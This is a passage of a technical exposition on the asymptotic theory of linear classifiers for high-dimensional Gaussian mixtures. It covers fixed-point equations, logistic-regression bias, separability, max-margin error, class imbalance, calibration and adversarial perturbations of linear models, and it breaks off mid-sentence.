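Setting three derivatives to zero determines m, q and δ. By the second part of the theorem, if keeping w out of some set raises the simpler problem's optimum by a fixed amount with high probability, then the trained weights lie in that set with high probability. Applying this to the set of vectors w whose μ′w and |w|² are close to the solution shows that the trained classifier has the values of m and q found above.

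*The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture* (Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) gives this proof for convex losses with a ridge penalty. Fixing m and q confines w to a non-convex set, so at fixed values the comparison gives only a lower bound on the training loss. The matching upper bound holds for the overall minimum.

If both classes have covariance Σ, changing the variable from w to Σ^(1/2)w restores a matrix of independent standard normal entries. No single change of variable standardises both classes when their covariances differ. Akhtiamov and colleagues cover that case by proving a version of the theorem with a separate pair of Gaussian vectors for each class.

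### Leaving one example out

A second method, on which Mai and Liao base their proof, starts from the trained classifier and removes one example. Let w₋ᵢ be the weights obtained without example i, and let Rᵢ and rᵢ be that example's signed scores under w and w₋ᵢ, respectively. Example i was not used to fit w₋ᵢ, so rᵢ behaves like a test score.

At the minimum, the weights satisfy λw = −(1/n) Σⱼ ℓ′(Rⱼ) yⱼxⱼ. Subtract the same equation for w₋ᵢ. The other examples' scores barely change, so a first-order expansion is accurate for them and gives

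w − w₋ᵢ ≈ −(1/n) ℓ′(Rᵢ) H⁻¹yᵢxᵢ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss without example i. The difference has length of order 1/√p, which is too small to matter for a fresh input. But it is aligned with xᵢ, whose length is of order √p, so it changes the score of example i by an amount that does not vanish:

Rᵢ − rᵢ ≈ −δℓ′(Rᵢ), where δ ≈ (1/n) tr(ΣH⁻¹)

The quadratic form (1/n) xᵢ′H⁻¹xᵢ concentrates on this trace, as in the derivation of the Marchenko–Pastur equation. Rearranged, the relation is Rᵢ + δℓ′(Rᵢ) = rᵢ, the defining equation of the proximal operator. Hence

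Rᵢ ≈ prox_δ(rᵢ)

An example's training score is the proximal map of the score r it would have had if left out of training, with the same δ for every example. For least squares without a penalty at p/n = 0.5, δ equals 1 and the map is (r + 1)/2. An example that would be misclassified with a score of −0.4 if left out therefore scores 0.3 when it is included.

Mai and Liao's leave-one-out proof needs a positive ridge penalty and a continuously differentiable loss, which excludes the hinge loss. The min-max proof covers the hinge loss but needs Gaussian data. The leave-one-out proof extends more easily to other distributions because its main requirement is that quadratic forms concentrate.

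### The full system

Mai and Liao's system covers a broader class of distributions. For a Gaussian mixture with means ±μ and shared covariance Σ, its non-Gaussian terms vanish. Let r = m + √q ε and define

h(r) = (prox_δ(r) − r)/δ = −ℓ′(prox_δ(r))

The gradient equation above then says that λw is the average of h(rᵢ)yᵢxᵢ over the training set. Thus h(rᵢ) is the weight that example i carries in the solution. The system is

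- η = E h(r), γ² = E h(r)² and θ = −E h′(r)
- Q̃ = (θΣ + λI)⁻¹ and δ = (1/n) tr(ΣQ̃)
- m = η μ′Q̃μ
- q = η² μ′Q̃ΣQ̃μ + (γ²/n) tr(ΣQ̃ΣQ̃)

| Scalar | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m, √q | Mean and standard deviation of the signed test score |
| δ | How far training on an example can move its own score |
| η | Average weight that an example carries |
| γ² | Average squared weight, which sets the noise in w |
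| θ | Average curvature of the smoothed loss |

The test error is again Φ(−m/√q). In the limit, the trained weights behave like Q̃(ημ + γΣ^(1/2)z/√n), where z is a vector of p independent standard normal variables. This is a signal term plus Gaussian noise, and the two terms in q are their contributions to the score's variance. Fitting an intercept adds one unknown and one equation to the system. In practice, one solves the system numerically by starting from a guess and updating the scalars in turn. Mignacco and colleagues stopped when the predicted test error changed by less than about 10⁻⁸ between rounds.

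Squared loss shows how the system contains the earlier formulas. Here h(r) = (1 − r)/(1 + δ), a linear function of r, so the expectations need only the mean and variance of r:

- θ = 1/(1 + δ)
- η = (1 − m)/(1 + δ)
- γ² = ((1 − m)² + q)/(1 + δ)²

The first line turns Q̃ into (Σ/(1 + δ) + λI)⁻¹, which is the deterministic equivalent from the previous section, with the same δ. The equations for Q̃ and δ no longer involve m or q, so they can be solved first. The equations for m and q are then linear in m and q respectively. With identity covariance, no penalty and p/n = 0.5, the solution is δ = 1, m = 0.69 and √q = 0.72. This gives an error of 16.9%, which agrees with the direct calculation for Fisher's discriminant.

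For any other loss, h is nonlinear, so θ, η and γ² depend on the full normal distribution of r, and all the equations have to be solved together.

### Message passing and the replica method

The same equations also come from analyzing approximate message passing, an algorithm that alternates between computing the training scores from the current weights and updating the weights from the scores. Each score computation subtracts a correction for an example's past influence on its own score. With that correction, the errors in the weights behave like Gaussian noise at every step, and a recursion in a few scalars, called state evolution, tracks their variance. *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) uses such an algorithm to study logistic regression. A fixed point of the recursion solves the paper's system of equations. At a fixed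 point of the algorithm, the gradient of the loss is zero, so the weights are those of the trained classifier. The proof then has to show that the iterates approach this point.

The replica method comes from the physics of disordered magnets. It gives each weight vector a probability proportional to exp(−training loss/T) and averages the logarithm of the normalising constant over random data sets. To find this average, it computes the average of the constant's k-th power for whole numbers k, assumes the resulting formula holds for every k, and lets k go to zero. Letting the temperature T go to zero as well leaves only the minimiser of the loss. The step from whole numbers to k = 0 has no general justification, so the replica calculation is not a proof, whereas the other three routes are proofs under their stated assumptions. Still, the method has a good record on this problem. Mignacco and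 colleagues note that it reproduces the equations they prove, and that physicists had used it to study a closely related model by 1990.

### Bias and noise in logistic regression

Sur and Candès apply the theory to unpenalised logistic regression in the teacher-student model, with label probabilities given by a logistic curve. In their solution, each estimated weight equals the true weight times a factor shared by all weights, plus normal noise. Classical theory instead predicts nearly unbiased weights, because this is maximum likelihood with a correctly specified model.

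In their main simulations, n = 4,000, p = 800 and the true log-odds have variance 5. The predicted multiple is 1.499, so the estimates are about 50% too large. The noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 4.744, compared with 2.66 from the classical formula. Both standard deviations are for features of variance 1/n, and the nonzero true weights in one simulation were ±10. With ten samples per feature, which is safe by common rules of thumb, the weights are still 17% too large. The average multiple over 68,000 simulated data sets with n = 8,000 and p = 800 was 1.1681, and the predicted value was 1.1678.

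At p/n = 0.2, a new input whose true log-odds are t receives a predicted logit of about 1.5t plus normal noise with standard deviation 2.1. The inflation alone turns a true probability of 90% into a predicted 96%. It distorts only the probabilities, because multiplying all the weights by 1.5 changes no predicted label. The noise changes the direction of w, which makes the classifier pick the less likely label for about 18% of inputs, according to the angle formula for the teacher-student model.

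Once we know the multiple, we can divide the fitted weights by it to correct their bias. The multiple depends on the true weights only through the variance of the log-odds. Sur and Candès estimate this variance by training on smaller and smaller subsamples until a linear classifier can fit all their labels, since the p/n at which this happens determines the variance. On one data set, their method estimated a multiple of 1.511, close to the theoretical 1.499. *SLOE* (2021) emphasizes that without a correction, predicted probabilities remain biased however large the data set becomes. It also notes that dividing the weights by the multiple reduces their variance as well as their bias. In the example above, this lowers the noise in the logit from 2.1 to 1.4 but leaves the 18% unchanged.

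Significance tests also become inaccurate. At p/n = 0.2, 10.8% of standard p-values for features with no effect fell below 5%, and 0.136% fell below 0.01%, almost fourteen times too many. The theory corrects this by rescaling the usual chi-squared distribution of the likelihood-ratio statistic by a factor that equals 1.166 at p/n = 0.1. With this correction and n = 8,000, 5.01% of p-values for such features fell below 5%.

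These results require unpenalised logistic regression to have a finite solution. When p/n exceeds the separability threshold, some linear classifier fits every training label, so no finite solution exists.

### What the loss and the penalty change

With identity covariance, the matrix Q̃ is a multiple of I and cancels from m/√q. The system then gives

test error = Φ(−|μ|² / √(|μ|² + (p/n)·γ²/η²))

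This is the averaging classifier's formula with p/n multiplied by γ²/η². The loss and the penalty affect the error only through this ratio, which equals E h²/(E h)² and measures how unevenly training weights the examples. It is 1 when all examples have equal weight and larger otherwise. A trained classifier performs as well as plain averaging would with nη²/γ² examples.

Solving the system for the running example at p/n = 0.1 gives the following comparison:

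| Method | γ²/η² | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1 | 7.1% |
| Least squares, no penalty | 3.6 | 8.2% |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 7.9 | 9.8% |

Logistic regression gives most of its weight to the few examples that are hard to fit. With 1,000 examples and 100 features, it does no better than averaging about 127 examples. The component of its coefficient vector along μ is also 1.8 times too large.

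A heavy ridge penalty removes the unevenness because training then nearly reduces to averaging. As the penalty grows, h(r) in the fixed-point equations tends to the constant −ℓ′(0) and γ²/η² tends to 1 for logistic, squared and hinge loss.

Mignacco and colleagues show that this limit is optimal in the balanced isotropic case, where the averaging classifier's error equals the Bayes-optimal error. The Bayes-optimal error is the lowest expected error that any method can achieve from the training data when μ is equally likely to point in any direction. It is 8.7% in the running example at p/n = 0.5.

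The advice to use a huge penalty can fail when the classifier has an unpenalised intercept, as in the work of Mignacco and colleagues. If one class is even slightly larger, a very large λ shrinks the weights to zero but not the intercept, so the classifier assigns every input to the larger class. The best penalty is then finite, and in their calculations the error stays strictly above the Bayes-optimal one. The excess error comes from the intercept, not the direction of w, because averaging with a well-chosen intercept remains Bayes-optimal for unequal classes. The problem can arise even with equal class probabilities, because a finite sample rarely contains exactly as many examples of each class. In simulations with 10,000 features, a large enough penalty still ruined the classifier.

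### Why squared loss is optimal for Gaussian mixtures

Logistic regression's poor performance in the table reflects a general result that squared loss is optimal for high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures. Mai and Liao report two earlier proofs, one by Taheri and colleagues for unpenalised training and one of their own for training with a ridge penalty.

A short argument from the system shows why. Stein's lemma states that E[f(ε)ε] = E f′(ε) for a standard normal ε, and it gives E[h(r)ε] = −θ√q. The mean square of h is at least the sum of the squares of its mean and of its correlation with ε, so

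γ² ≥ η² + θ²q

Equality requires h to be linear in r, which happens only for squared loss, up to scaling. Without a penalty and with identity covariance, θ²q equals η²|μ|² + (p/n)γ². Substituting this and rearranging gives

γ²/η² ≥ (1 + |μ|²)/(1 − p/n)

At the lower bound, the error formula becomes the one for Fisher's discriminant. Therefore, when p is below n, every other convex loss that has a solution without a penalty does worse than least squares.

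A similar argument covers ridge penalties and general covariances. The shape of Q̃ depends only on λ/θ, and a suitable choice of λ gives squared loss the same λ/θ as any competing loss, so the inequality again favours squared loss. But with a badly chosen λ, squared loss can easily do worse than logistic regression. For instance, unpenalised least squares is no better than chance at p = n.

The argument also depends on the score being normally distributed, and squared loss can lose its advantage when the informative directions in the data are not Gaussian.

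### More than two classes

A linear classifier for K classes has K weight vectors, which form the rows of a K × p matrix W. It computes one score per class and predicts the class with the largest score. In *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models*, Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues (2021) derive the limiting error for K Gaussian classes with arbitrary means μₖ and covariances Σₖ, under a broad range of convex losses and penalties.

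For a fresh input from class k, the K scores are jointly normal with mean Wμₖ, plus any intercepts, and covariance matrix WΣₖW′. The diagonal entries are the variances of the scores, and the off-diagonal entries are the covariances between them. The test error depends on both. Suppose the correct class's score exceeds another class's by 1 on average, and each score has variance 1. The other class's score is higher 24% of the time if the two scores are uncorrelated, but only 13% if their correlation is 0.6, because much of the noise then cancels in the difference.

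With K classes, the fixed-point system keeps its form, but for each class m becomes a vector of K means, and q and δ become K × K matrices. The proximal operator minimises over all K scores at once because cross-entropy, the usual multiclass loss, depends on them jointly. Squared loss is simpler to train because it splits into K separate regressions, but computing its test error still requires the cross-correlations between them. When the penalty is ridge and the class covariances share their eigenvectors, the p-dimensional parts of the system reduce to averages over eigenvalues and the components of the class means.

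Loureiro and colleagues proved their multiclass result with approximate message passing because, at the time, the Gaussian comparison method could not handle a loss that couples a matrix of weights nonlinearly. The method also could not handle unequal class covariances, a limitation that a later theorem by Akhtiamov and colleagues removes for two classes. Loureiro and colleagues also assume, without proof, that the fixed-point equations have exactly one solution.

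## Linear separability and the gap between training and test scores

A training set is linearly separable if some weight vector w gives every example a positive signed score, yᵢw′xᵢ > 0. Scaling up such a w drives the logistic loss towards zero without reaching it, so unpenalised logistic regression has no finite solution on separable data.

On separable data, gradient descent therefore makes the length of w grow without bound, but the direction of w converges. An example with a large signed score u has weight −ℓ′(u) ≈ e⁻ᵘ in the gradient, so the examples with the lowest scores eventually contribute nearly all of it. The margin of a unit-length w is its lowest signed score on the training set, and the maximum-margin classifier is the unit vector with the largest margin. A 2018 theorem by Soudry and colleagues states that the direction of w converges to this classifier under gradient descent,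 and *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) builds on that theorem. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) shows that logistic regression with a ridge penalty has the same limit as the penalty shrinks to zero, including when it fits an intercept. The maximum-margin classifier is also the original, hard-margin form of the support vector machine.

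### The separability threshold

In the proportional limit, the training data become linearly separable at a sharp threshold in p/n. The threshold follows from a bound in the min-max derivation, which limits the mean squared movement of the training scores to (p/n)(q − m²/|μ|²). If w is scaled so that its component orthogonal to μ has length 1, and t is its component along μ, then m = t|μ|, q = 1 + t², and the bound equals p/n.

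The cheapest way to remove all negative scores is to raise them to zero and leave the others alone. The data are separable if the budget exceeds this cost for some t:

p/n > min over t of E[(√(1 + t²) G − t|μ|)₊²]

Here G is standard normal and (x)₊ means max(x, 0). Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, prove that this threshold is sharp.

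If μ = 0, the labels carry no information and the objective is (1 + t²)/2. Its minimum is 1/2, at t = 0. This recovers Cover's 1965 result that random labels become separable once n falls below 2p. In the running example, the objective is 0.5 at t = 0, 0.132 at t = 1 and 0.170 at t = 2, with a minimum of 0.130 near t = 1.14. So with 1,000 samples, some linear classifier fits every training label once there are more than about 130 features, even though the best possible classifier errs on 6.7% of inputs.

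At the threshold, the test error of the separating direction equals p/n. About p training examples lie exactly on the decision boundary, because it takes about p equations to determine a vector with p entries. These are the examples that would have had negative scores if left out of training, so their share of the training set equals the test error. The running example therefore has an error of 13.0% at p/n = 0.13. The error of logistic regression rises to the same value at the threshold, from 9.8% at p/n = 0.1.

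Lyu and colleagues extend the threshold to unequal classes and classifiers with an intercept. If one class makes up 15% of the running example, their formula lowers the threshold from 0.130 to 0.088. In the teacher-student model, a noiseless teacher makes the data separable at every p/n, because the teacher separates the classes. With a noisy teacher, the threshold depends on how strongly the labels follow the teacher's score.

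### The error of the maximum-margin classifier

The same budget determines the classifier beyond the threshold. With |w| = 1, the limiting margin τ is the largest number for which some angle θ between w and μ satisfies

E[(τ − |μ| cos θ − G)₊²] ≤ (p/n) sin²θ

The test error is Φ(−|μ| cos θ) at that angle. For the running example, the solution is as follows:

| p/n | Margin τ | Training examples on the margin | Maximum-margin error | Least squares error, no penalty |
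|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0 | 13% | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 35% | 14.7% | 16.9% |
| 1 | 1.07 | 53% | 16.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.56 | 74% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| 4 | 2.18 | 92% | 21.3% | 21.8% |

The maximum-margin error has no peak at p = n, because the classifier only has to keep every signed score above a bound, rather than make every score exactly ±1. Least squares has lower error than maximum margin when p/n is below about 0.4 and higher error in the other rows of the table. The two errors are nearly equal at p/n = 4, because most examples then lie exactly on the margin and so have the same signed score, as in least squares. Averaging has lower error than both at every p/n in the table.

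Montanari and colleagues prove the corresponding formulas for the teacher-student model. Their simulations, with 800 features and 20 repetitions per setting, agree closely with the theory for isotropic features. The test error again rises steadily with p/n beyond the threshold and approaches 50%.

The margin also rises with p/n, so a larger margin goes with a larger error. Classical margin theory suggests the opposite, since its bounds improve as the margin grows. In this setting, a standard textbook bound on the test error is 4√(p/n)/τ. It stays above 3.5 in the running example, which is uninformative because the test error cannot exceed 1. Montanari and colleagues found that in their isotropic examples the bound remains above 1 even without the factor of 4. The bound depends on the ratio of √(p/n) to τ, and τ grows roughly as fast as √(p/n) simply because extra dimensions make any labels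 easier to fit.

### Double descent in classification

In the running example with |μ| fixed, the test error of gradient descent on the logistic loss increases monotonically with p/n. It rises more steeply near the threshold and then levels off. A second descent can occur only if the added features carry new signal.

Deng and colleagues model this by giving each input d features and letting the classifier use only the first p. In the linear version, every feature carries the same amount of signal, so |μ|² is proportional to p/d. In the polynomial version, later features carry less and less signal. Below the threshold, the test error first falls as the classifier gains useful features, then rises as the logistic fit becomes unstable. It falls again once the data are separable. Simulations of the mixture with n = 200, d = 600 and 500 repetitions match the predicted curves.

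For the linear version with d = 3n and |μ| = 2 when all the features are present, solving the equations gives a threshold of p/n = 0.37, where the test error is 36.8%. The test error falls to 25.3% at p = n and 9.3% with all the features, so the classifier with the lowest test error fits all the training labels. In the polynomial version, the test error can instead be lowest before the threshold if the first few features carry nearly all the signal.

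A related example from Montanari and colleagues has 400 samples and 800 relevant features. Beyond the threshold, the test error falls as the classifier gains relevant features, until it has all 800, and then rises as irrelevant ones are added. The second descent therefore occurs because the information in the added features reduces the error more than estimating their weights increases it.

Deng and colleagues also report that more training data can increase the error in the polynomial version. This result is hard to interpret because their formula makes the signal depend on p/n, so raising n with p fixed also weakens the signal in the same p features. In the linear version, where the signal does not weaken in this way, more data reduced the error at every p.

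### Benign overfitting

Benign overfitting means that a classifier fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and its test error still tends to the lowest possible value. Double descent describes only the shape of the error curve, so it can occur without benign overfitting. In the linear example above, the error descends a second time but ends at 9.3%, when the lowest possible error is 2.3%.

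The standard conditions come from linear regression, where Bartlett and colleagues proved them in 2020 for the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, list the extension to classification as future work for their own model. The true weights must have bounded length, and the eigenvalues of Σ must satisfy three conditions:

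- Their sum divided by the largest one is small compared with n.
- After removing the k largest, with k small compared with n, the sum of the rest divided by the largest of the rest is at least of order n.
- The squared sum of the rest divided by the sum of their squares is much larger than n.

The signal then lies in a few strong directions, and very many weak directions absorb the noise in the labels. The ratio in the last condition is never larger than p, so the condition cannot hold in the proportional limit. Benign overfitting in this sense therefore requires p/n to grow without bound.

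For classification, a rough calculation with the isotropic mixture gives a condition on the signal. Suppose a fraction f of the training labels are flipped and p is much larger than both n and n|μ|². Different inputs are then almost at right angles compared with their lengths, so every example becomes a support vector with nearly equal weight. The maximum-margin classifier is nearly the averaging classifier, and its error on correctly labelled inputs is about

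Φ(−(1 − 2f)|μ|² / √((1 − 2f)²|μ|² + p/n))

This tends to zero if |μ| grows and p is much smaller than n|μ|⁴. Overfitting is thus benign when p is well above n|μ|² and well below n|μ|⁴, although the upper limit is the essential one. With 100 samples, 100,000 features, |μ| = 10 and a tenth of the labels flipped, the classifier fits all the flipped labels and still misclassifies only about 1% of correctly labelled test inputs.

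### The distribution of training scores

A training error of zero says little about how the classifier treats individual examples. Lyu and colleagues describe the whole distribution of scores for the isotropic mixture with unequal classes. On test data, the signed score in each class is normal with standard deviation 1, when |w| = 1. On training data it has the distribution of

max(τ, r)

where r is the test score. Training moves every score that would have fallen below the margin up to the margin, and leaves the rest of the distribution unchanged. Below the separability threshold, training scores follow the proximal map from the previous section. As p/n approaches the threshold, δ grows without bound and the proximal map of the logistic loss approaches the same shape, up to scale.

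Their main simulation has n = 10,000, p = 4,000, |μ| = 1.75 and a minority class with 15% of the examples. Above the margin, the histograms of the training scores follow the predicted normal curves. The other training scores pile up on the margin, including those of more than half of the minority class. Solving the limiting equations for this case gives 61% of the minority class and 18% of the majority class on the margin. The predicted test errors are 25.1% for the minority and 3.1% for the majority, although both training errors are zero.

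They also looked for the pattern in three real data sets, two of which use features from a pretrained network:

| Data | Features | Examples | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-cell RNA: two types of T cell | 2,000 | 953 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 images: deer and dogs, ResNet-18 features | 512 | 555 | 10% |
| IMDb film reviews: sentiment, BERT features | 768 | 6,377 | 2% |

In all three, normal curves cut off at the margin fit the training scores, and test accuracy is lower for the minority class. The review data are separable even with eight examples per feature, which is less surprising given that only about 130 reviews are in the minority class. These checks support the shape of the distribution, but they are weaker evidence for the theory's numerical predictions, which assume identity covariance. The paper offers conjectures, with some numerical support, for more general covariances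 and for three or more classes.

### Why the minority class loses more accuracy

The two classes share a single limit on how far their scores can move. At the best intercept, the total movement is the same in both classes, since otherwise shifting the intercept would reduce the movement needed. With a minority share of 15%, the average minority score therefore moves about 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7 times as far as the average majority score. The intercept also shifts the decision boundary towards the minority mean, which causes the extra test errors.

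Overfitting explains only part of the difference. In the simulated mixture, even the classifier with the lowest overall error misclassifies 10.5% of the minority and 1.2% of the majority, because favouring the more common class reduces overall error. Learning from limited data multiplies both error rates by about 2.5, which adds almost 15 percentage points for the minority but only 2 for the majority.

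Margin rebalancing requires a larger margin for the minority class than for the majority. Lyu and colleagues show that this moves the intercept without changing the direction of w, so one can apply it after training. The ratio of margins that minimises the average of the two class errors sets the intercept to zero. In the simulated mixture, this ratio is about 4.4 and gives both classes an error of 10.3%. The average of the class errors falls from 14.1% to 10.3%, but the overall error at the original class proportions rises from 6.4% to 10.3%. Rebalancing is therefore useful when minority errors are more serious than majority errors or when the minority will be more common in later use.

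Rebalancing matters more when the imbalance is extreme. Lyu and colleagues let the minority share shrink while |μ| grows, and find three regimes. They can be written in terms of n₊, the number of minority examples:

- If p/n₊ is much smaller than |μ|², both errors tend to zero without rebalancing.
- If p/n₊ lies between |μ|² and |μ|⁴, the minority error tends to 100% without rebalancing, while a suitable ratio brings both errors to zero.
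- If p/n₊ is much larger than |μ|⁴, no ratio does better than chance on average over the two classes.

The last boundary is the same as the upper limit for benign overfitting, with n₊ in place of n. The result requires the noise coordinates to be independent and have light tails, but they need not be normal.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if the label is +1 for 80% of the inputs to which it assigns a probability of 80%, and likewise for every other probability. Logistic regression turns a score s into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). In the balanced mixture, the true log-odds given the score are (2m/q)s, so the classifier is calibrated only if q = 2m. Otherwise, multiplying the weights by 2m/q calibrates it.

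For unpenalised logistic regression in the running example at p/n = 0.1, this factor is about 0.41, so a predicted probability of 95% corresponds to a true probability of about 77%. Beyond the separability threshold, the weights grow without limit during training and every predicted probability tends to 0 or 1. At p/n = 0.5, which is beyond the threshold, 14.7% of predictions are wrong even though all the predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

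Lyu and colleagues fix |w| = 1 before computing probabilities and find that calibration gets worse as the classes become more unequal. This is probably largely due to the rebalancing they apply first, which sets the intercept to equalise the class errors rather than to give correct probabilities. An input with a rebalanced score of zero gets a predicted probability of 50%, but its true probability of belonging to the minority class equals that class's share, for example 15%.

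Berta and colleagues split the expected log loss into two parts. Calibration error is the part that the best transformation of the predicted probabilities would remove, and refinement error is what remains. In the balanced mixture, refinement error depends only on m/√q, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as test error. Calibration error also depends on the length of w.

Refinement error and calibration error generally reach their minima at different ridge penalties. In the running example, refinement is best with an infinite penalty, but calibration is best with a finite one because a very heavy penalty shrinks all predicted probabilities towards 50%. Choosing the penalty by log loss therefore gives a compromise that is optimal for neither. Berta and colleagues propose minimising refinement error first and then rescaling the weights on held-out data. Held-out data are essential because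 training scores are too high, and on separable data, fitting the scale to them would make it infinite. Unequal classes also require a new intercept.

In one case with p/n = 0.5 and a best possible error of 10%, their formulas predict that this reduces the log loss by 2%. Across the covariances and difficulties they explored, the reduction reached 25%. They also tried the procedure on neural networks and boosted trees, using the loss after rescaling as an estimate of refinement. The procedure lowered the log loss on most of the 65 tabular data sets with at least 10,000 samples, but results on smaller data sets were noisier.

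### Penalising the scores instead of the weights

Another remedy for overconfidence changes the loss itself. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, add a convex penalty on each score, so the loss for an example with signed score u becomes

(1 − α) log(1 + e⁻ᵘ) + αf(u)

where f is symmetric around zero, for instance u². Label smoothing, which replaces a label of 100% with something like 95%, is a special case. The new loss has its minimum at a finite score, so training gathers the scores around this value instead of pushing them ever higher.

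Near its minimum the loss is almost quadratic, and a quadratic loss gives the direction of Fisher's discriminant when p is below n. Beck and colleagues prove that other convex losses with a finite minimum also give Fisher's direction for Gaussian data, but their proof is for the average loss over the whole distribution. With p/n fixed, the training scores are not normal and the direction matches Fisher's only approximately. In their simulations, the direction of w changes abruptly as soon as α is positive and then stays nearly constant, while the length of w continues to depend on α.

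The change of direction does not always reduce the error. Because squared loss is optimal, no convex loss with a finite solution and no penalty on the weights can have an error below 16.9% in the running example at p/n = 0.5. Unpenalised logistic regression converges to the maximum-margin classifier, which has an error of 14.7% there, so adding a score penalty of any strength increases the error.

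The benefit is largest when the features have little noise along μ. If they have none, w = μ separates the data at every p/n, but the maximum-margin classifier equals it only while p/n is below 1/2. Above 1/2, the noise in the other directions is separable on its own, and using it increases the margin. With a score penalty, a multiple of μ gives every example the ideal score and is the only solution while p < n. The penalty therefore raises the limit for perfect test accuracy from p/n = 1/2 to 1. Between these values, a weak penalty produces grokking, in which a model first overfits and generalises only much later in training. The delay grows without bound as α goes to zero.

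The size of the noise at right angles to μ doesn't affect the accuracy of the score-penalised classifier when p is below n, because the weights can shrink to compensate. It does affect the accuracy of the maximum-margin classifier, which depends on the length of w. Beck and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 features of aeroplane and cat images. When they stretched the features at right angles to the difference between the class means, accuracy dropped substantially without the score penalty and much less with it.

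## Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier misclassify it. In a well-known example from 2015, a neural network mislabeled a photograph of a panda after a change too small for people to notice. Linear classifiers are also vulnerable, and for them the worst perturbation has an explicit formula.

### The worst perturbation of an input

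Suppose an attacker who knows w can add any vector v of norm at most e to an input. The signed score changes from y·w′x to y·w′x + y·w′v, so the attacker makes y·w′v as negative as possible. Its lowest value is −eD, where D is the dual norm of w, the largest value of w′v over all v of norm at most 1. Three norms are in common use:

| Norm of the perturbation | Worst perturbation of size e | Dual norm D |
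|---|---|---|
| L2: its length | Move the input a distance e along w, against the label | Length of w |
| L∞: the largest change to any feature | Change every feature by e, against the sign of its weight | Sum of the absolute weights |
| L1: the sum of the absolute changes | Change only the feature with the largest absolute weight | Largest absolute weight |

The loss of eD is the same for every input. The robust error is the probability that a test input is misclassified after its worst perturbation. In the mixture model, the signed score is normal with mean m and variance q, so

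robust error = Φ(−(m − eD)/√q)

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, give this formula for any norm and covariance. With identity covariance and L2 perturbations, D equals √q and the robust error is Φ(−(|μ| cos θ − e)). For the running example at p/n = 1 and e = 0.5, this gives:

| Classifier | Test error | Robust error |
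|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| Averaging | 10.6% | 22.7% |
| Maximum margin | 16.1% | 31.3% |
| Least squares, no penalty | 50% | 69.1% |

With 500 features, a typical input has length 22, so the perturbation is only about 2% as long as the input. A random perturbation of the same length would typically change the score by 0.02 standard deviations, while the worst perturbation changes it by 0.5.

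Every training example is at least 1.07 from the maximum-margin classifier's decision boundary, so a perturbation of size 0.5 cannot change any of its training predictions. But its robust error on test inputs is well above that of averaging. Maximising robustness on the training set is therefore a poor way to make a classifier robust on new data when p/n is this large.

In this isotropic L2 case, test error and robust error both depend only on the angle θ, so the classifier with the lowest test error also has the lowest robust error at every e.

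### How the perturbation size scales with p

An L∞ attacker can change every feature by up to e. If the weights behave like independent normal draws, the sum of their absolute values is about 0.80√p times the length of w, so with identity covariance the attack lowers the margin by about 0.80e√p standard deviations. At p = 500, changing each feature by 0.028 lowers the margin as much as an L2 perturbation of size 0.5. At p = 50,000 with the same e, the margin falls by 5 standard deviations and the robust error of the averaging classifier is nearly 100%.

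The limit is informative only when the size e of an L∞ perturbation is c/√p for a constant c. A fixed e gives a trivial limit, and an e that shrinks faster than 1/√p has no asymptotic effect. The corresponding size grows like √p for L1 perturbations and stays fixed for L2 perturbations.

This scaling assumes that the weights are spread over a number of features proportional to p. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, justify it by noting that the sum of absolute weights is of order √p for the true weight vector, and so presumably for any good classifier. The assumption fails if a few features carry all the signal. A classifier that uses one feature loses only e standard deviations of margin, which is 0.028 in the example. The effect of an attack of size c/√p on this classifier vanishes as p grows.

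The scaling also assumes that |μ| stays fixed as p grows, so each feature carries less signal. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi make this explicit by measuring e relative to the same norm of μ, since a perturbation comparable to μ can move an input from one class to the other. For image classifiers, attack sizes are usually fixed per pixel, which makes sense if extra pixels add signal, because |μ| then grows too.

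### Training on perturbed examples

Adversarial training replaces each training example with its worst perturbation for the current weights. For a decreasing loss, the worst perturbation lowers every signed score by eD, so the problem becomes ERM with a shifted margin. Training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢw′xᵢ − eD) + (λ/2)|w|²

This is still a convex problem, because yᵢw′xᵢ − eD is concave in w and a decreasing convex function of a concave function is convex. The convex Gaussian min-max theorem therefore applies as before, with D as an additional scalar to determine. For L2 perturbations and identity covariance, D is √q, so there is no new unknown. The problem in m, q and δ becomes the earlier one with a shifted score,

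E M_δ(m + √q(G − e)) − (p/n)(q − m²/|μ|²)/(2δ) + λq/2

where G is standard normal. Its solution gives the test error Φ(−m/√q), and the robust error follows from the formula above. The perturbation size in training need not equal the one at test time.

Other norms are harder because rotating the data changes them, so the answer depends on the individual entries of μ and not only on its length. For L∞ perturbations, D is the L1 norm of w. Like the lasso penalty, it shrinks each weight towards zero in the limiting problem and sets the small ones exactly to zero. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi assume that the entries of √p μ have a limiting distribution, and for unequal variances they also require μ to be an eigenvector of Σ. Taheri and colleagues also cover more general covariances and the teacher-student model, but their predictions require solving min-max problems in eight or nine scalars. In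 both papers, the predictions closely match simulations at moderate dimensions, with 400 features in the first and 200 in the second.

### Robust separability

Adversarial training has its own separability threshold. The training set is robustly separable if some w satisfies yᵢw′xᵢ > eD for every example. When it is, adversarial training without a penalty has no finite solution, as with ordinary separability.

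Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove that robust separability appears at a sharp value of p/n. For L2 perturbations and identity covariance, the data are robustly separable if

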